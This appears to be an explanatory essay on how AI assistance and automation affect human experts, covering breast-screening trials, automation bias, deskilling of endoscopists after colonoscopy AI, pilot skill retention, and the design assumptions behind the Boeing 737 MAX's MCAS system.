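The interval cancer rate in MASAI was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had designed the trial to test whether the rate with AI was at most 20 percent higher, and the result fell narrowly within that limit. So we can be fairly confident that cutting the readings by almost half did little harm, but the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) nevertheless presented the 12 percent as a reduction that AI had achieved.

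The higher sensitivity with AI may partly reflect harmless cancers, which raise the figure just as dangerous ones do. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that radiologists found at screening. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so sensitivity was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The difference of about 65 may come from cancers that the next screening would have found, cancers that would never have caused trouble, or partly from chance.

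Some of the results are encouraging. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and none of the extra in situ cancers were of the lowest grade. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89). The next round of screening should provide clearer evidence, because if AI found cancers early, there should be fewer left to find.

The MASAI trial used only one reading centre, one make of mammography machine, one AI system and 16 radiologists, nearly all of them experienced. It had no group in which AI read alone. Radiologists received the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall the riskiest 1 percent together, so we can't tell which of them led to the detection of more cancers.

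### PRAIM and the safety net

In the German PRAIM study, radiologists made up their own minds before they saw what the AI had flagged as suspicious. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and one or both could use a viewer with AI.

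The software tagged the examinations it rated least suspicious, about 57 percent of the total, as "normal." It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert showed where the suspicious area was and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The alert appeared in 2,233 of the 260,739 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and in 204 of those cases the woman had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the alert more than a thousand times, and learning how often they were right will take years of follow-up.

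Overall, the researchers estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. More than half of the increase was in situ cancer, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. The study has no interval-cancer results yet, so it is weaker evidence than MASAI that the extra detections help women.

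It is also weaker because examinations were not randomly assigned. Radiologists chose for each one whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to get through the examinations tagged normal quickly, then went back to their usual software for the rest. They did this because they would have to discuss most of the suspicious cases with colleagues, which was easier if everyone used the same viewer, and because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the control group had more than its share of suspicious mammograms.

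Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group, judging by which radiologists read them and whether they had the normal tag. They also tried the method on a comparison where AI could have made no difference, and correctly found almost no difference. But weighting can only correct for what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist switched software because something in an image looked worrying, weighting would not correct for that.

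### Screening programmes in late 2026

Several screening programmes in Sweden and Denmark already use AI, largely because of staff shortages, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. A 2026 position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, concludes that AI-supported reading has a place in the future of mammography, but notes that the fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant.

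England is still testing this approach in a trial called EDITH, which began in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the trial will test whether software can replace the second human reader. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

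In MASAI, PRAIM and EDITH, at least one radiologist looks at every mammogram. The case for letting AI read some of them alone rests mostly on old images and simulations. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from the English health service. The AI alone caught 54 percent of cancers and the first human reader caught 44 percent, with slightly more false alarms from the AI. (Both percentages are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted many later cancers.)

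Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Radiologists would have had 57 percent less to read and would have recalled 15 percent fewer women than in the control group, while finding about 17 percent more cancers. In the actual study, radiologists recalled 1,905 women in the AI group despite a normal tag, and 20 of them had cancer. A programme that stopped reading these examinations would miss those 20 cancers and spare nearly 1,900 women an unnecessary recall. Someone would have to decide whether that is acceptable, and who is liable when a cancer is missed in an examination that no human read.

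### When the AI is wrong

The trials provide little evidence about how an AI's mistakes affect a radiologist's judgement. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by introducing mistakes deliberately. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

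| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures imply that the inexperienced radiologists got about 62 percent of the 40 mammograms right and the very experienced ones about 71 percent. Someone who copied every suggestion would have got 70 percent right.

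The experiment shows that automation bias can affect even radiologists with many years of practice, but not how often this happens in a clinic. The researchers set the error rate at 30 percent, and only five of the readers were very experienced. Every reader saw a suggestion for every image, so we don't know how well they would have done without suggestions.

A newer experiment with brain scans did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms in 20 scans, with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 percent of readings, compared with 63 percent without AI. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60 to 47 percent, and for very experienced readers it did not change. Experience seems to protect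 people better here than in the Dratsch experiment, though each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

Radiologists can also go wrong by trusting the AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing the clinical history did. Very confident predictions improved the diagnoses, but uncertain ones made them worse.

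Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both opinions came from the same X-ray. For example, suppose a patient has a 20 percent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The radiologist notices a faint shadow that doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a chance of 33 percent. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 33 percent. The radiologist has learnt nothing new and should stay at 33 percent, but one who treats the AI's answer as separate evidence will double the odds again and arrive at 50 percent.

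In their model, a radiologist who gives the AI too little weight only loses some of its benefit, but one who counts the same evidence twice can perform worse than a radiologist without AI.

Newer work suggests that AI helps some radiologists more than others, which the average doesn't show. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data, counting each diagnosis as right or wrong. Accuracy was 90.1 percent without AI and 90.6 percent with it. Radiologists gained more from AI if they were less accurate than others with similar calibration (how well their confidence matched their accuracy), or better calibrated than others with similar accuracy. The benefit of calibration makes sense, because someone who knows when they are likely to be wrong also knows when to take advice.

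Radiologists may behave differently with real patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, at a hospital that routinely used AI. Radiologists' agreement with the AI depended on what it had found, changed over time, and varied persistently between radiologists, so they were apparently not just accepting or ignoring all its results.

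### How a programme can gain while some readers are misled

A screening programme benefits if AI helps radiologists catch more cancers than it leads them to miss. AI can have both effects at once, and may have done so in PRAIM.

Radiologists using the AI viewer found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, radiologists found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000. If the tag caused the whole difference by making radiologists less careful, it led them to miss about 16 cancers. The counts are small and radiologists chose which viewer to use, so the true number could be zero. But even 16 missed cancers would be far fewer than the 204 that radiologists found after a safety-net alert.

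A woman with one of the 16 cancers would still be worse off because of the AI, and an average would not show this. A programme can look for such cases by reviewing the mammograms of women with interval cancers and checking which AI results the radiologist received.

The balance was better in PRAIM than in Dratsch's experiment partly because PRAIM's software was much more accurate than the fake AI. The way PRAIM's software gave advice probably helped too. Its alerts appeared in fewer than 1 percent of examinations, and only when the AI was confident and the radiologist had already formed an opinion. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions helped when the AI was confident.

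Agarwal and colleagues also used their data to work out who should diagnose each case, given the cost of a radiologist's time. In most cases, the best choice was the AI alone or a radiologist who could not see its prediction. Showing the radiologist the prediction was rarely best, though it would be best much more often if radiologists could learn to combine it correctly with their own assessment.

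Screening programmes can apply this idea without letting AI decide alone. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's results, so an AI error could not sway their first reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), examinations above a set risk score went to a group discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers in ScreenTrustCAD than two radiologists did, with 4 percent fewer recalls.

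MASAI combined dividing cases with giving radiologists advice, so it does not isolate the effect of the division. Most of the saving in work clearly came from the division. A trial that hid the scores and marks from half of the radiologists would show whether the advice added any benefit.

When a programme uses AI scores to decide which cases get a second reader, a software update can change which cancers get one, even if the rule stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian data. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. Both gave a 10 to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. When researchers ran Google's system live at 12 English sites,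 the mix of scores differed from the earlier data and they had to reset the threshold.

The division also changes the radiologist's job. In MASAI, the list for single reading contained about one detected cancer per 1,000 examinations, a fifth of the usual rate. Bainbridge would expect attention to slip when there is so little to find. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on AI once studies have shown it to be safe. MASAI enrolled women for only 20 months, which may be too short to reveal either problem or any loss of unaided skill, which researchers have looked for in colonoscopy.

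## Colonoscopy with AI: do specialists lose the skill when the aid is removed?

In a colonoscopy, a specialist called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large intestine and inspects the lining on a screen, mostly while pulling the tube back out. The endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes them on the spot. Many adenomas are only a few millimetres across.

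The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopist has a higher rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly the endoscopist inspects the lining.

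Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining of the colon. The endoscopist still steers the camera, judges whether each box marks a real polyp, and removes any polyps. False alarms are common. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, cite reports of 26 or 27 per colonoscopy, though most vanish almost at once.

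In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. In their own study, they examined how well endoscopists who regularly use AI perform without it.

### Four Polish centres

The four centres in the study introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on or off automatically according to the date, so the same endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They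 left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction so that the endoscopists had time to get used to the software.

Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent), a fall of about 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). On days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3 percent).

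The endoscopists' detection rate was 28.4 percent before they had any AI. In the second period, it was 22.4 percent without AI and 25.3 percent with it, so comparing only these two rates would overstate the benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have done this, because the endoscopists in the comparison group had already got used to AI.

### Other explanations for the fall

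Unlike the radiologists in the German breast-screening study, the Polish endoscopists could not choose when to use AI, so they are unlikely to have kept the easy patients for days with AI or for days without it.

A change in the patients between the two periods is harder to rule out. The later group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The analysis adjusted for both sex and age, but it only divided age into under 60 and 60 or over. The researchers did not know why 37 percent of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

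Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients from the waiting lists may have been less likely to have adenomas than the centres' earlier patients. The endoscopists may also have been rushed, although they had less screening to do. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long each inspection took.

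Results from the days with AI offer a partial test of whether deskilling caused the decline. If AI had added its usual eight percentage points and nothing else had changed, the detection rate on those days would have been about 36 percent. It was 25.3 percent, lower than the rate before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients or the pace of work would explain why detection was lower than expected both with and without AI. Deskilling could also explain it, but only if the endoscopists had become worse even when using AI.

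A few endoscopists also account for much of the result. The average detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five women among the 19, and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the 14 men, whose fall could be due to chance. The published counts imply that the women account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, and there is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more. The centres that started with the highest rates also fell the most, as we would expect if those rates were partly luck.

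Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades, especially as the endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. People can become less attentive much faster than they can forget how to do something. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, was surprised by the result and suspects over-reliance, according to Rogelberg (2025). If he is right, the endoscopists may still have had the skill but stopped making the effort to use it.

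The harm to patients may be smaller than the headline figure suggests. Specialists found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). But these are rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest change.

In one of several letters the journal printed about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may be reallocating their skill. An endoscopist who trusts the software to spot polyps might spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on getting the whole lining into view, which the software cannot do. On this view, the loss is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is off or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but nobody measured whether the Polish endoscopists had improved at anything else. In their reply, Budzyń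 and two co-authors describe the study as a way of generating hypotheses and say that trials must now establish whether the effect is real.

### Where endoscopists look

Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, describes an eye-tracking experiment by Joel Troya and colleagues. With AI switched on, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen, and they mistook normal lining for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that the endoscopists were waiting for the AI's boxes to appear instead of searching systematically.

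Shorter eye movements are not clearly bad. The review *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* reports that endoscopists who look more at the edges of the picture find more polyps, so a gaze that stays in the middle would be a bad sign. But *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* (2025) found that slow eye movements go with better detection, probably because endoscopists have to rest their eyes on a small polyp for at least a tenth of a second to recognise it. Eyes that move slowly also cover less distance. Troya's experiment measured gaze while the AI was running, so it does not show whether the habit persists once the AI is off.

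### Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists for three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and used a running score to track whether each group's results were improving or worsening. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. It improved among endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of 25 percent or more, and stayed about the same among those who had started lower.

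The Polish and Japanese endoscopists both alternated between working with and without AI, so that cannot explain the different results, but the length of the studies might. Endoscopists gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. In a three-month study, a temporary disruption could look like a loss of skill. The Japanese centre may also have been unusual. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial that welcomed the Japanese results, points out that some of the researchers had developed the AI system and that the study excluded beginners.

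Henry and East point out that, in the Japanese data, endoscopists found about twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it (31 against 16). They suggest that the AI's boxes may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. The researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference. They think the two patient groups probably differed in ways that the matching did not capture. This is plausible, but it also weakens their main finding. If the patients examined without AI had more disease to find, the endoscopists' results without AI may look better than they should.

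In their 2026 trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its complete removal. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

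| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Detection by the experienced Norwegian endoscopists changed little in any phase. A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate seems unlikely for them, because the confidence interval of the odds ratio for detection after AI versus before runs from 0.76 to 1.12. Of the 13 endoscopists, six did worse after AI than before it, five did better and two stayed the same.

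Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was real but temporary. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using it. Alternatively, AI may make endoscopists worse only at finding very small polyps. The Norwegian trial did not count these, and detection of advanced adenomas did not fall in the Polish study.

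Or perhaps the experienced Norwegians had never relied on the software. The software did not improve their results, and someone who ignores an aid loses little when it is removed. In interviews with 13 Canadian endoscopists, Barkun and colleagues found that early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert, while most late-career ones found the alerts distracting and stopped using the software. The Polish study also included many experienced endoscopists, but its equipment switched on automatically, so they did not have to choose to use it.

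### What pilots forget

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, but only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off.

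The pilots could still fly by hand. They made some speed and altitude errors but mostly kept to the assigned course. They had much more trouble with the mental work of navigation, which the flight computer normally handles. Without the computer, only one of the 16 made no significant error in the arrival, the approach or the climb-out after an abandoned landing. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

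The researchers also made instruments fail while secretly disabling the warnings. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When the altimeter on their side lagged, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, though another altimeter in the cockpit was correct. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 slowed down until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times.

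Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills, like tying shoes or riding a bike, tend to last once learnt well. Reasoning about a situation takes deliberate thought and fades sooner. A 1971 experiment found the same pattern in newly trained pilots who had not flown for four months.

Casner and colleagues did not test their pilots before they began using automation, so some of them may always have been weak at diagnosis. But the pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, and the pilots' minds wandered 20 percent of the time with the flight computer on, compared with 5 percent without it. The researchers suspect that pilots keep the skill if they follow along while the computer navigates and lose it if their minds wander.

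An endoscopist using detection software still does all the steering, which takes hand-eye coordination, but the software takes over some of the searching, which takes sustained attention. If endoscopists are like pilots, we would expect them to keep handling the instrument well but search less carefully. The Polish results are consistent with this.

Flight crews sometimes have to take over from the autopilot with no warning. In June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flyable, but the disconnection surprised the crew. One of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew did not understand what was happening in time to recover. All 228 people on board died a little over four minutes after the first false readings. Lack of practice in hand-flying at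 high altitude and the out-of-the-loop problem both contributed to the accident, and it is hard to say how much each mattered. Endoscopists do not face such a sudden change, because they know before they start whether the AI is on, and they can stop and look again.

### Never learning the skill

All of the Polish endoscopists and nearly all of Casner's pilots had learnt to work without the automation. People who train with AI from the first day may never acquire the skill, which some researchers call "never-skilling". A before-and-after study cannot detect this, because these trainees have no earlier ability to compare with.

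AI helps trainees while it is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Digestive Endoscopy Training* describes a randomised trial in which trainees with AI had an adenoma detection rate 13 percentage points higher than trainees without it, with the largest relative gain among beginners. In Norway, though, inexperienced endoscopists did not clearly keep their gain. Their rate was 31.9 percent before AI and 36.3 percent after it was removed, but nearly all of the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for changes in the patients. The endoscopists had apparently learnt little from months of seeing polyps pointed out to them, though they had not got worse. Some of them did fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the result is imprecise.

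In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better in their later independent work than those who had trained conventionally. But the study included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

The best randomised evidence on learning comes from laypeople doing school exercises. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. About half, chosen at random, could ask a chatbot for help, and for the fraction problems the chatbot already had the answers. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems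 to solve alone.

In all three experiments, the people who had used AI did worse on these problems. The second experiment is the more reliable of the two on fractions because the researchers tested everyone's ability at the start. In the first, weak participants could use the chatbot to get past the entry requirement, which probably exaggerated the difference. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved 71 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the others. They also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could be due to chance. The differences in skipping in the first and third experiments were too large for chance to explain.

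Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. The group without AI had just practised on 11 problems and seen the correct answer after each mistake, while many in the AI group had practised very little. The experiments therefore seem to show a failure to learn, along with some loss of willingness to try. People who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people without AI. However, people chose how to use the chatbot, so the hints may not explain the higher score.

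The results with fractions may not apply to medicine. The participants were not professionals, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The researchers also tested them immediately, so the effect may have worn off within hours. Trainee endoscopists, moreover, have supervisors who can make them search before they look at the AI's box. Similar questions arise about programmers who learn with AI.

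### Practice, audits, or letting the skill go

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77 percent of physicians said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Doctors most often propose regular work with the AI switched off as a remedy. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for all endoscopists, in routine work or on simulators, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees.

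But the Polish endoscopists already did 47 percent of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI. If AI did make them worse, spending time without it was not enough to prevent this. Similarly, the pilots in Casner's study who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than the rest. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Practice probably has to be varied and come with feedback, for example from a colleague who reviews the video and points out what the endoscopist missed.

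When experienced endoscopists like those in Norway practise without AI, their patients seem to lose little, because the AI was not helping much. Trainees have the most to learn from working unaided, but their patients also lose the most when the AI is off. A supervisor watching the same screen would reduce that loss.

Hospitals could also audit results with and without AI separately, as Van de Sande and colleagues propose, since a good combined figure could conceal a decline in unaided performance. This is sensible for a whole clinic but difficult for an individual endoscopist. By the usual formula, a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before AI and 800 after to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each in the three months before AI, so one of them would take nearly five years to perform 800. A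 clinic also needs to record its baseline before it installs the software.

The last option is to accept the loss of skill. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade says he used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they no longer need to, because surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

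Accepting the loss of skill makes sense if the new method works better than the old one, is nearly always available, and does not depend on the old skill. Keyhole surgery may have met these conditions, but detection software has not yet. An endoscopist still needs a trained eye to dismiss two dozen false alarms and to find what the software misses. Levartovsky and Kopylov note that AI has done little to improve the detection of serrated polyps, a flatter kind that can also lead to cancer. If deskilling explains the Polish figures, experienced endoscopists with AI found no more adenomas than they used to find on their own, and perhaps fewer.

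## The Boeing 737 MAX: a control system built on assumptions pilots were not told about

The Boeing 737 MAX is a version of Boeing's best-selling airliner that entered service in May 2017. By March 2019, two had crashed minutes after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, false readings from a sensor led software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had considered the risk that MCAS might activate when it should not, and accepted it because the company expected pilots to recognise the problem and stop it within seconds. But Boeing had not told most pilots that MCAS existed.

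### What MCAS was for

In 2011, with Airbus selling a more fuel-efficient rival, Boeing decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits too low for the new engines to fit in the old position. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

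On the MAX, the nose tended to rise further when the angle was already high. In one test manoeuvre, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, though US rules require a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so the company added MCAS.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel to avoid constantly pushing or pulling on the column. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, describes how the software worked. MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the measured angle of attack passed a threshold, it moved the stabiliser to lower the nose, then moved it back once the angle had fallen.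 A pilot could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches, but it started again if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later. To keep it from restarting, the pilot had to flip two cutout switches, which disconnected the electric trim motor, and then trim by turning a wheel by hand.

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor read much too high, lowering the nose did not bring the reading below the threshold, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down. These sensors fail fairly often because birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or had to be repaired, replaced or adjusted.

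Boeing had built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for a military refuelling tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the column.

The MAX version of MCAS was also fairly weak at first: it worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing therefore extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Indonesian investigators later found in a simulator that after two activations with no response from the pilot, the control column became too heavy to move.

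### Lion Air flight 610

The first aircraft to crash was less than three months old. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays in late October 2018. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor, but the replacement read about 20 degrees too high.

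That evening a crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight, and MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. The captain noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself and flipped the cutout switches. When he turned the trim motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched the motor off again and trimmed by hand until landing. His entry in the maintenance log mentioned the conflicting speeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta flushed part of the air-data system, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft.

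The next crew took off the following morning. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker started, and soon his speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The first officer, who was also answering calls from air traffic control, took more than a minute to find it.

When the crew raised the flaps, the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down for ten seconds. They put the flaps back out, which disabled MCAS, but there is no sign that they knew why this helped. About two minutes later they raised the flaps again.

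Over the next five minutes MCAS activated 21 times, and the captain countered it each time. By KNKT's timings, MCAS trimmed nose-down for a total of about 23 seconds in the last five of these activations, and the captain trimmed nose-up for about 28. He then asked the first officer to take over, apparently without explaining how much he had been trimming. In the next four activations MCAS again trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds, but the first officer trimmed nose-up for only about 10.

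The first officer was soon pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force while the captain told the controller that all the instruments showed different altitudes. Neither pilot used the cutout switches. The aircraft hit the Java Sea one minute after the first officer took control, killing all 189 people on board.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 7 November 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to expand the emergency procedure in their flight manuals. The order described what a false angle-of-attack reading might do and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. It did not mention MCAS, and neither did a bulletin that Boeing had issued the day before. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines on 10 November.

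The Ethiopian crew therefore had more guidance than the Lion Air crew when they left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees more than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started, and his speed and altitude readings were wrong. Once the flaps were up, MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed this. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, MCAS activated again. He fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down from the first when the crew flipped the cutout switches.

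The pilots had followed the main step of the procedure but still had to pull hard on the column to stay level. The first officer tried the manual trim wheel and said it was not working. The engines were still near take-off power, and at high speed the air pressing on the tail can make the wheel very hard to turn. About 32 seconds before impact, the pilots apparently turned the motor back on and briefly trimmed nose-up. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground. All 157 people on board died.

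### What Boeing assumed

| Assumption | Where Boeing recorded it | Who knew | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots would recognise a false activation as runaway trim and stop it in about four seconds | Hazard assessment and internal design documents | Boeing and the FAA | None of the three crews responded as expected |
| One sensor was enough | The system design, which the hazard rating allowed | Some engineers, but not the chief project engineer | One false reading was enough to set off MCAS on all three flights |
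| Repeated activations were no worse than one | An email summarising a meeting in June 2016 | Engineers and test pilots at Boeing | The second crew to fly with the faulty sensor had to counter MCAS more than 20 times |
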